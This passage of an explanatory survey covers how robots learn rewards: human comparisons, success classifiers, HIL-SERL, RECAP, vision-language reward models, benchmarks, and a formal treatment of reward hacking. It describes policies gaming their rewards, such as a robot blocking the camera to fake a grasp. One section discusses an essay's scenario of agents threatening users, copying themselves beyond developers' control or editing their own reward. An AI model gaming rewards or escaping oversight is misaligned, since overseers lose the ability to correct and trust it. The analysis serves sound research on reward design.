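With totals of 3 and 1.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>) ≈ 82%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to 79%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the scores to give that answer a higher probability. Chess Elo ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

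The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 10 to the reward for every step would change no prediction about clips of equal length. If attempts could end early, the constant could still affect behaviour, because a positive one would reward prolonging an attempt and a negative one would reward ending it. Christiano and colleagues gave every attempt a fixed length, which avoids this problem, but they did so for another reason. Ending an attempt when the robot falls over would give the policy information about the task that no person had provided.

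On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained from 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as policies trained on the tasks' own rewards. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips where the robot was standing upright.

The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Nine hundred pairs of clips contain at most an hour of video, so the person judged only a small sample of what the robot did. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, based on backward rotation and height. This reward produced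 a backflip too, but they considered it less elegant. They gave the feedback for the learned backflip themselves, so this is a fairly favourable test of how well an ordinary user could teach one.

People can only reward what they can see. In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have made the problem worse, because people would have kept approving the illusion. In the simulated robot tasks, the original rewards penalised strong motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a person watching a video can't see force. A robot trained this way on the mug task could learn to put the mug down neatly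 while gripping it far too hard.

The timing of the questions also matters. A reward model that learned only from comparisons made early in training captured only part of the true reward. In the video game *Pong*, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. People had not been asked about endless rallies because the agent was still unskilled when the early clips were recorded, and no such rallies had happened yet.

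### When a small error becomes expensive

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still produce a bad policy, just as the railway proxy was accurate for every setting except the collision. The usual measure of the damage is **regret**, the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores safe placements of a mug at 0.9. In one attempt out of 1,000, the robot leaves the mug balanced on the edge of the shelf, which deserves 0, but the model gives it 1. The model's average error over these attempts is 0.001, but a policy that fully optimises the model's score would always leave the mug on the edge, giving a regret of 0.9, which is 900 times the average error.

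A limit on the error for *every* outcome would prevent this. If the model is never wrong by more than ε, the regret from choosing the outcome it rates highest is at most 2ε, because the model can overrate that outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A low average error is much weaker evidence. The average error would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee an error below 0.05 for an outcome that makes up a thousandth of the data.

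Limiting the change in behaviour also helps. If training could make edge placements at most ten times as common as in the data, they would occur in at most 1% of attempts and reduce true reward by at most about 0.009. But the robot would have to stay close to its existing behaviour, which is a serious restriction if that behaviour isn't good.

Gathering new human judgements as the policy changes allows larger improvements. Once the robot starts balancing mugs on the edge, the new data will include many of those placements, and a person can mark them as failures. This works only if the person can see the problem and the failures do little enough harm to be acceptable while the robot learns.

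### Teaching a robot to recognise success

For tasks with a clear end, people can label images of the finished job. A **success classifier** is a network trained to distinguish these images from images of unfinished attempts, and its output is used as the reward. Unlike a large pretrained video model, it learns one task from examples collected for that task.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, describes the danger in this method. A policy trained to get a high score may reach a state unlike anything in the classifier's training images, and the classifier may wrongly accept it. A mug classifier that has seen only mugs on shelves and mugs on tables might accept a mug held up in front of the shelf. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) concludes that a classifier trained once can avoid exploitation only if its negative examples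 cover the entire state space. Nobody could collect that many examples for a space of even six dimensions.

Alternatively, the policy can supply the missing negatives. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) presents VICE, a method that adds the states the policy visits to the classifier's training data, all labeled as failures. If the policy starts to exploit a false positive, that state appears often among the negatives, and its score falls.

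VICE labels real successes as failures too, but they still earn a higher reward than false positives because they also appear among the person's positive examples. If a state is equally common in the positive examples and the policy's attempts, the classifier gives it a probability of about 0.5. A false positive appears only in the policy's attempts, so its probability might fall to 0.01. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, as in *SERL*, the real success scores −0.7 and the false positive −4.6. However, a success unlike any of the person's examples, such as a mug at the far end of the shelf, is treated like a false positive.

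In simulated tasks, VICE did better than a classifier trained once with negatives from a randomly acting policy. On the two harder tasks, it even beat training on the true success signal, probably because a probability gives more guidance than a yes or no. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* takes a more direct approach and asks the user about a modest number of states during training. This takes some of the user's time, but the user can confirm unfamiliar successes.

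The clearest example on real robots is HIL-SERL, which combines a success classifier with human help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative data points per task for the classifier, which took about five minutes. If the classifier made mistakes, they could collect more examples of those cases. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations for most tasks and let the robot practise while an operator watched. The operator could take over with a 3D mouse when the robot got stuck, and did so less often as the robot improved.

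The table compares HIL-SERL with policies trained by imitation. For most tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of attempts and corrections as HIL-SERL. Corrections are impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation policies had 50 demonstrations for the first task and 200 for the second instead.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
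|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 s |
| Fitting the top of an IKEA shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 → 2.4 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 s |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not given |
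| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 → 3.8 s |

Each of these results comes from 100 trials. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the difference from imitation is far too large to be luck. On the memory card task, the policy's success rate was higher than the 97% accuracy of the classifier used to judge it. This is possible because the classifier doesn't need to be right about every image, as long as its errors don't lead the policy to a different goal.

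The human help probably helped keep the classifier reliable as well as speeding up learning. Luo and colleagues found that the robot's movements on the memory card task narrowed into a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections during training. The robot therefore spent most of its time in states like those people had shown it, where the classifier was likely to be reliable. With no demonstrations or corrections, the policies never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they succeeded in 48% of attempts to insert the memory card, none of the attempts at the dashboard task and all of the attempts to flip the object.

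The classifier does not measure speed, so the incentive to finish quickly came from the discount factor, as in the earlier mug example. For the memory card, the team defined success as full insertion without locking, partly so that the robot could easily try again.

Later tests suggest that the perfect scores depend on the task. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL levelled off below its best performance on tasks that need both precise position and precise orientation, such as standing an object upright. The competing method, which learns small adjustments to an existing policy, passed 90% success within 40 to 90 minutes. Comparisons like this also depend on whether an attempt rescued by an operator counts as the robot's own success. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares HIL-SERL with other methods on five real tasks, counts an attempt as an autonomous success only if nobody intervened.

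### Success labels and corrections for a pretrained model

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies similar feedback to a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In its method, RECAP, people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step before the attempt ends, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure.

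The size of the penalty determines how much risk of failure the robot will accept to save time. The robot takes 50 steps per second. If the penalty were 5,000, a shortcut that saved ten seconds, or 500 steps, would be worth taking unless it raised the chance of failure by more than about ten percentage points. Whoever chooses the penalty makes this tradeoff for the user, even though the label contains only a yes or a no.

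A label at the end of a ten-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. RECAP trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict how many steps remain before success. Suppose it predicts 400 remaining steps at one moment and 320 after the robot has taken 50 more steps. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the *advantage* is +30. If the prediction had fallen only to 370, the advantage would be −20. RECAP marks each action as positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold, and trains the policy on all the actions, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot works, the program sets this input to positive to steer the policy toward positive actions.

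An operator can also take over to correct a mistake, and RECAP marks everything the operator does as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always make good corrections, and that in practice even consistent corrections can't be guaranteed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and the robot refines things like speed through its own practice.

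The team tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. RECAP more than doubled the model's successes per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with before it practised on the robot. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Improving the box assembly took two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The results are impressive for tasks that involve liquids and cloth, but human raters judged success, so any fault that they regularly overlook would not show up in these results.

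In one experiment, a stricter label changed a robot's goal. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the team counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had to write a formula for the collar's position, but people still had to notice the problem, label the attempts and reset the scene. The test was also narrow, with one orange shirt in a fixed starting position.

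### Rewards from the world itself

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed an "era of experience", in which agents would rely less on human judgements of how good an action looks and learn more from its measured consequences. Users' feedback would adjust which measurements count. An agent helping someone get fit might receive a reward based on heart rate and sleep, and the user could change the balance if the programme became exhausting. This approach would deal with the grasping illusion if it measured the weight in the robot's hand, for example. It would also let an agent discover methods that a human judge would have rejected as unpromising.

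The essay *Reward Function Design* argues that the proposal leaves the central problem unsolved. Measurements can reward the wrong behaviour, and an agent rewarded for positive feedback has a reason to get it by any means, including threats. The fitness agent could raise its reward by forcing the user to exercise. Punishing bad behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the motive, because if the reward depends only on what others can observe, the agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying.

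The essay also argues that the reward may correct a planning agent too late. The agent judges its plans with a learned value function, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. The reward usually corrects such mistakes after the agent acts, but by then the agent may have copied itself out of the developers' control or edited its own reward.

The practical reply is that developers will find and fix such faults, as they do with other software. An agent that can learn from being told its answer is wrong can also learn from being told it cheated, and customers won't pay for one that keeps cheating. Users could also delay a reward until they are sure they won't regret it, or cancel it if they do. If reward hacking made agents useless for difficult work, developers would have to solve it before agents became very powerful.

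Waiting makes rewards sparser and takes up the human time that the agent was supposed to save. Commercial pressure also corrects only the faults that customers notice. For a robot folding shirts, the reply seems largely right, because the owner will see the collar and a badly folded shirt does no lasting harm. The objection applies to agents that can hide a failure or cause one that nobody can undo. It was written mainly about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, one that learns much as a human brain does, so the robot experiments provide little evidence for or against it.

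## Can vision and language models judge whether a task is done?

People who label attempts by hand have to start again for every new task. Large pretrained models could take over some of this work in two ways. A language model can write a reward function as code, which runs during training and needs measurements such as a mug's position. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can instead score a video of the attempt against the instruction. This second method needs only camera images and a sentence.

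### Language models that write reward code

The best-known system of the first kind is Eureka, from 2023. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes several candidate reward functions. A program trains a policy with each candidate and measures how well the policy does the task. The model then receives the results, including how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes new candidates based on the best one. After several rounds, the program keeps the reward function whose policy did best. The paper's title calls the result "human-level reward design".

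Eureka automates the cycle of writing, training and rewriting that Zhao and Campos wanted to spare users. Someone still has to specify the goal, because the program needs a separate measure of success to choose between candidates.

The code also needs values for its variables. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods like Eureka depend on the simulator for exact information about the world, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

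Like ARM-FM, described earlier, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards use language models to write reward code for each task. Some other systems combine such code with other evidence. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CoRe, which starts with a reward written as code and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences. The correction could in principle cover qualities that are visible but hard to code, such as whether a shirt looks neatly folded.

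### Five questions about the same video

A score of 0.8 for a video may be an 80% chance that the task is done or an estimate that the task is 80% complete, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues therefore sort 114 reward models into five families by the question that each model's output answers. The table applies these questions to a robot that puts a mug on a shelf and then knocks it off. The mug lands unbroken and within easy reach.

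| Family | Question | How the answer should change when the mug falls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | From done to not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | Down from 100% |
| Relative | Which is better? | The moment before the fall is better than the moment after |
| Temporal value | What can still be achieved, and how soon? | A few more seconds to go, with perhaps almost the same chance of eventual success |
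| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Each part changes in its own way |

The temporal value depends on the robot as well as the scene. A slow robot needs more seconds to finish than a fast one in the same state, and a clumsy robot has a lower chance of recovering the mug. RECAP's value function, which predicts the number of steps until success, is a temporal value.

The right family of methods depends on how the score will be used. To choose the best of ten finished attempts, the scores only need to rank them correctly. Stopping a robot before it drops something requires predicting the failure. If the score is used as a reward at every step, it has to decrease when the mug falls, or the robot isn't penalized for knocking it off.

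### Scoring frames out of order

If a vision-language model receives the frames of a successful demonstration in order, it can produce plausible progress estimates without using the images, simply by giving each frame a slightly higher percentage than the one before. GVL (Generative Value Learning), a method that needs no training on robot data, removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames.

GVL samples frames at regular intervals and gives them to the model, with the first labeled as 0% complete and the rest in random order. The model estimates a completion percentage for each shuffled frame, and a program sorts the estimates into the frames' original order to give a progress curve. A frame with the mug above the shelf should get a higher percentage than one with the mug on the table, wherever the two appear in the shuffled list.

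Researchers usually judge such curves by **value-order correlation** (VOC), which measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the frames. VOC is 1 if the scores rise throughout, about 0 if they are unrelated to time, and −1 if they fall throughout. Chen and colleagues tested GVL on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories. The average VOC was 0.572 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.218 with Qwen3-VL-8B, and −0.019 with Molmo2-8B. The last two are smaller models that anyone can download.

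### Reading the probability of one word

Chen and colleagues suspected that the smaller models understood the videos but were bad at writing precise numbers. Their method, TOPReward, doesn't ask for a number. The prompt contains the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word of its answer:

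r<sub>t</sub> = log P("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

A probability of 5% gives a reward of −3.0, 50% gives −0.7 and 90% gives −0.1. Scoring longer and longer portions of the video produces a curve that should rise as the robot approaches its goal. This calculation doesn't need later frames, so a program could do it while the robot is still working.

The exact question matters. Chen and colleagues also tried measuring the probability the model assigned to the words of the instruction itself. This worked less well, they suggest, because an object's presence alone makes its name more probable. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not it has been peeled.

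With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward achieved a VOC of 0.874 on the Open X-Embodiment datasets, compared with 0.218 for GVL. On 497 successful attempts from the team's own real-robot videos, TOPReward scored 0.942 and GVL 0.316. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TOPReward did worse than GVL, scoring 0.430 against 0.572. One possible reason is that Google's interface wraps every prompt in chat formatting, which the team found could substantially reduce performance on the open models.

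The scores depend on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. The typical probability of "True" was therefore about 29 times higher with the correct instruction. A version of the method designed to detect success also separated 150 successful attempts from 129 failures well. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time.

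Chen and colleagues then used the scores to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should copy most closely. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and weighted each step by e<sup>0.2Δr</sup>, capped at 2, where Δr is the change in reward. A step counted 1.22 times as much as one with no change if the reward rose by 1, and 0.82 times as much if it fell by 1. Average partial success across the six tasks was 6.8 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for ordinary imitation. Every task improved, but with only ten trials each, some of the smaller gains may be luck. The robot was copying people rather than practising to raise its score, so it had no opportunity to exploit the model's mistakes.

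### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Liang and colleagues tested a program that ignores the video and scores each frame by how much time has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its scores always rise, so its VOC is a perfect 1.000, higher than that of every real model they tested.

An accurate model can even get a lower VOC than the clock. Suppose a robot lifts a mug, carries it to the shelf, puts it down and then knocks it off. If the true progress in five frames is 0%, 40%, 80%, 100% and 10%, a model that reports these numbers exactly has a rank correlation of 0.4 with time, while the clock has a correlation of 1.

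Researchers usually compute VOC only on successful demonstrations, where progress rises with time, so this penalty rarely arises. For the same reason, a high VOC doesn't show whether a model would detect the mug falling. Shuffling the frames doesn't solve this problem, because the model can still score well by recovering their order from any visual clues, even though it can't read the order directly.

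### Training a model to score attempts

Training data can introduce the same confusion between time and progress. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take eleven evenly spaced frames from each demonstration and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A robot that hesitates for five seconds therefore gets a higher label at the end of the pause than at the beginning. They use these labels to train three separate versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress and one to decide whether the task is complete.

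Training reduced the average error in the progress estimates from 0.378 to 0.302. A program that always answered 0.5 would have a lower average error, about 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that all three scorers improved a policy's average success in simulation, and that the progress estimates helped most. Using the progress estimates to weight demonstrations also improved results on four real tasks. A score can evidently be useful for training even when its individual values are far from the labels.

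Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues took a different approach and trained a model to grade finished attempts. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use five grades:

1. The final state shows no change relevant to the goal.
2. There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. There is good progress, but the final state violates one or more major requirements.
4. The final state misses a single minor requirement.
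5. The final state satisfies every requirement.

They chose grades after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained with a learned progress score did almost as well as policies trained with the true success signal, while those trained with a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can assign grades more consistently.

A model that has to recognise failure needs examples of it, but public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these successes. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, which turns a failure into a success by changing the goal. They also cut videos short, before the robot had finished the task.

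A vision-language model checked the generated examples and rejected those whose grade didn't fit. Lee and colleagues added attempts from RoboArena, where people score policies running on real robots. These attempts included natural failures. The team then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the resulting 45,072 graded attempts.

On 2,831 test attempts with labels that people had checked, the larger model's average error was 0.665 of a grade, down from 0.892 before this training. It narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at 0.691, and did better than every other model tested, though newer general-purpose models have since appeared. Its error varied widely between robots, and on one dataset from a two-armed robot it averaged 1.394 grades.

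The team then used the larger model's grades as the reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the model's training data. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person labelling each attempt | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

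The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. The gap between RoboReward and a person is less certain, since it is only two attempts out of 20 on the drawer task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, was less accurate than RoboReward on the test videos and helped the robot less.

*Robometer* (Liang et al., 2026) trains its reward model partly by comparing whole attempts. Comparisons are useful for failures, because one failed attempt is often clearly better than another even when neither has an obvious score. A single network estimates progress at each frame, detects whether the task has succeeded and predicts which of two attempts is better. Its training data contain more than a million attempts, including failed and mediocre ones, on 21 robot platforms.

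### Testing the judges on real failures

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test whether reward models track progress on the task or only the things that usually accompany success. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. People marked each completion, failed attempt and loss of progress. A program turned these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot undoes earlier progress.

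Four groups of videos, called *contrast suites*, separate success from a common clue to success:

- *Action–Effect* contains movements that look right but achieve nothing, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip.
- *Semantic/Ordered Constraint* contains skilful actions that break the instruction, such as putting an object in the wrong basket or doing the steps in the wrong order.
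- *Persistence/Reversal* contains results that the robot achieves and then loses.
- *Visibility* shows attempts through cameras that reveal only part of the evidence, usually alongside a view that shows enough.

The study tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, 7 general-purpose vision-language models, and 1 decision model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The team queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In a *sequence* query, the model received one frame per second from the whole video and had to give each frame a completion score. In a *pair* query, it received two neighbouring frames and had to say whether the second was closer to the goal or further from it.

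The table gives results for single-camera videos. The ranking column shows how well a model's final scores agree with how much of the task each attempt completed, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The general-purpose models in the table answered sequence queries.

| Evaluator | Order of frames (VOC) | Ranking finished attempts | Detecting lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
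| Clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

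The strongest models do well at **ranking finished attempts**. In 28 tasks with attempts of varying quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Final scores also work well for filtering attempts. When Liang and colleagues kept only the 10% of attempts that Robometer rated highest, all of them were fully complete, whereas 47% would be expected to be fully complete in a random selection.

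The strongest models also rarely scored convincing failures as highly as complete attempts. The team counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites received a final score at least as high as that of a typical complete attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 56% for TOPReward.

TOPReward's results are surprising because Chen and colleagues had found that it detected success well. Liang and colleagues rescaled each video's scores between the lowest and highest values in that video, which may partly explain the results. A failed attempt that ends at its highest score then gets the same final score as a success, even if the model never gave "True" more than a tiny probability. Chen and colleagues use this rescaling only to study progress within a video, and they compare different attempts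 with raw scores. But rescaling can't explain the drop in VOC from around 0.9 to 0.379, because it preserves the order of the scores. That drop could come from the policies in RRM-Bench-1K, which hesitate and retry more than human demonstrators do, or from Liang and colleagues' use of a different implementation.

**Detecting lost progress** is much harder. The true score changed 17,381 times between one second and the next, and 1,702 of these changes were falls. *Precision* is the share of predicted falls that really were falls, and *recall* is the share of real falls that the model predicted. The F1 score combines them, and is low if either is low. For GPT-6.1 Sol with sequence queries, precision was 0.736 and recall 0.244:

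F1 = 2 × 0.736 × 0.244 / (0.736 + 0.244) ≈ 0.366

This was the best result in the main comparison. When the model reported a fall it was usually right, but it missed three quarters of the falls. A program that answered "falling" every time would get an F1 of about 0.18, beating several of the specialised models and roughly matching TOPReward. RoboReward did worst because its five grades stayed the same through most changes. Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts, and it did that well. 93% of the attempts in its highest-rated tenth were fully complete.

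The type of query changes the result. With pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol caught more falls (a recall of 0.355) but raised more false alarms (a precision of 0.326), for an F1 of 0.340. Gemini 3.8 Flash was worse at detecting falls with GVL's shuffled frames than with either of the other two queries. The prompts also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, but it gives no sign that shuffling helps a recent model notice mistakes.

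Models detected some kinds of failure much more often than others. With sequence queries, the general-purpose models detected 12% to 39% of the falls caused by drops or failed releases, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement in the wrong destination. Unlike a drop, a careful placement in the wrong basket looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction. Robometer detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, although all 66 of those falls came from only seven attempts.

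Part of the difficulty comes from the benchmark's scoring rules. About half of the falls in score mark the end of a failed attempt, when the scoring program removes the temporary credit it gave during the attempt. A model that gives no credit until the mug is on the shelf would show no fall at that moment. The benchmark would count this as a miss, even though the model could still be judging the task sensibly. The low recall on drops is harder to explain this way, because the robot visibly loses hold of the object.

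### When the camera misses the important part

A wrist camera may show only the front of a drawer while the robot puts an object inside. Replacing a good view with a poorer one reduced accuracy for 24 of the 26 evaluators that could work with a single camera. None of the 27 evaluators could report that it lacked the evidence to judge.

The clearest test used 22 videos that showed nothing of the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases. Their instructions allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers, so this doesn't show that they can't recognise a useless view. With sequence queries, the same models gave almost constant scores, which is arguably the right response. Designers could add "cannot tell" to the permitted answers and test whether models use it correctly. The model ProgressLM can already answer that a question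 is unanswerable, but it does so when a demonstration doesn't match the task rather than when the view is poor.

Extra cameras help some models. With pair queries on 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for detecting lost progress rose from 0.348 to 0.514. Five specialised models that accept several views did better with one poor view and two others than with a single good view. The choice of main camera still affected their answers, so adding cameras doesn't guarantee a stable judgement.

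### Comparing models with people

Even a completed task can involve behaviour that people would reject. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared the judgments of three reward models with the scores that RoboArena's human evaluators gave to real attempts. The models were GVL, using GPT-5; ReWiND, which learns partly from artificial failures made from successful demonstrations; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained further to predict progress. For each pair of attempts at the same task, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the person did.

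The models agreed with people in 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and reorienting objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. Each attempt's total was the sum of the model's scores at every step, which could favor long attempts over short ones. Some disagreements may therefore come from this calculation rather than from the models' judgments of the task.

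A more basic problem is that the models can mistake a failed attempt for progress. In one test, the team's own robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another video, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while the robot poured some of the nuts outside the plate. Both attempts resembled progress because the lid moved towards the table and the nuts left the cup.

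### Adding examples of failure

Tian and colleagues argue that the main cause is a shortage of real failures in the training data. Failures take time and can damage robots, and laboratories often discard the ones they record because they want good demonstrations for imitation. Artificial failures are easier to produce but less realistic. For example, a video of a successful placement played backwards shows a mug rising smoothly from the shelf back into the gripper rather than falling to the floor.

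One experiment added examples of failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions together with videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed an example of how the reward should change during a failure, and agreement then improved by about 10%.

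To produce these step-by-step rewards, the team ran GVL ten times on pairs of attempts and kept a set of rewards that agreed with the person's preference. The rewards for the worse attempt became the example. This turns one human comparison into detailed feedback without anyone writing the rewards by hand, but agreement on which attempt is better doesn't guarantee that the reward fell at the right moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller for tasks with no recorded failures.

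The RoboReward experiments show that real failures from one robot platform aren't enough to train a model to judge other robots and scenes. Lee and colleagues trained a version of the smaller model without their artificial failures, leaving only real ones from the RoboArena platform. This hardly changed the model's error on RoboArena videos (from 0.806 to 0.797), but raised its error on the whole test from 0.845 to 1.450.

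The kind of failure a model learns from also matters. VLAC-Cut, which learned from attempts containing failures and recoveries, was the best of the specialised models at detecting lost progress from one camera, but it still scored half of the convincing failures as highly as a typical success. Examples of dropped mugs may teach a model to recognise drops, but not to check whether the mug is on the shelf that the person asked for.

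Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensors can't explain all of the disagreement. A camera can't record force, sound or temperature, but people judge these attempts accurately without touch or force sensors. This argument is convincing for the lid and the nuts, where the mistake is plainly visible. But more failure footage won't help a model detect faults that video can't show, such as the excessive grip force mentioned earlier.

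## What does a policy learn when its reward is slightly wrong?

A reward model that misses most of a robot's setbacks can still be good at sorting finished videos. Training a policy on its scores requires a more accurate model, because training selects for any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour the model overrates. An error in the reward can have no effect on the trained policy or come to dominate it, depending on which behaviour the error favours and what that behaviour replaces.

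### When can a proxy mislead?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the *true reward*, a reward function that completely captures the intended objective. Designers rarely have such a function, but assuming that one exists makes it possible to prove results about proxies.

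Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are **hackable** if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) > J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) and J<sub>true</sub>(π′) < J<sub>true</sub>(π)

Switching from policy π to policy π′ can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is **unhackable**.

Skalse and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any gain in this proxy is worth at least 1 to the owner, who can lose at most the clean kitchen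 in exchange, so the owner never ends up worse off.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing the other half, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. The second has a return of 0 under the proxy but 1 under the owner's true reward. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, which makes the proxy hackable.

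Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does, or both rewards rank all policies identically. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by ignoring some distinctions between policies and keeping others is therefore always hackable.

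The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the policy's *visit count*, the average number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return rises steadily across this space in one direction, like the height of a flat slope. The return under another reward function also rises steadily in one direction, and unless the two directions are exactly the same, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, so from any policy inside it, a small enough step of this kind leads to another policy.

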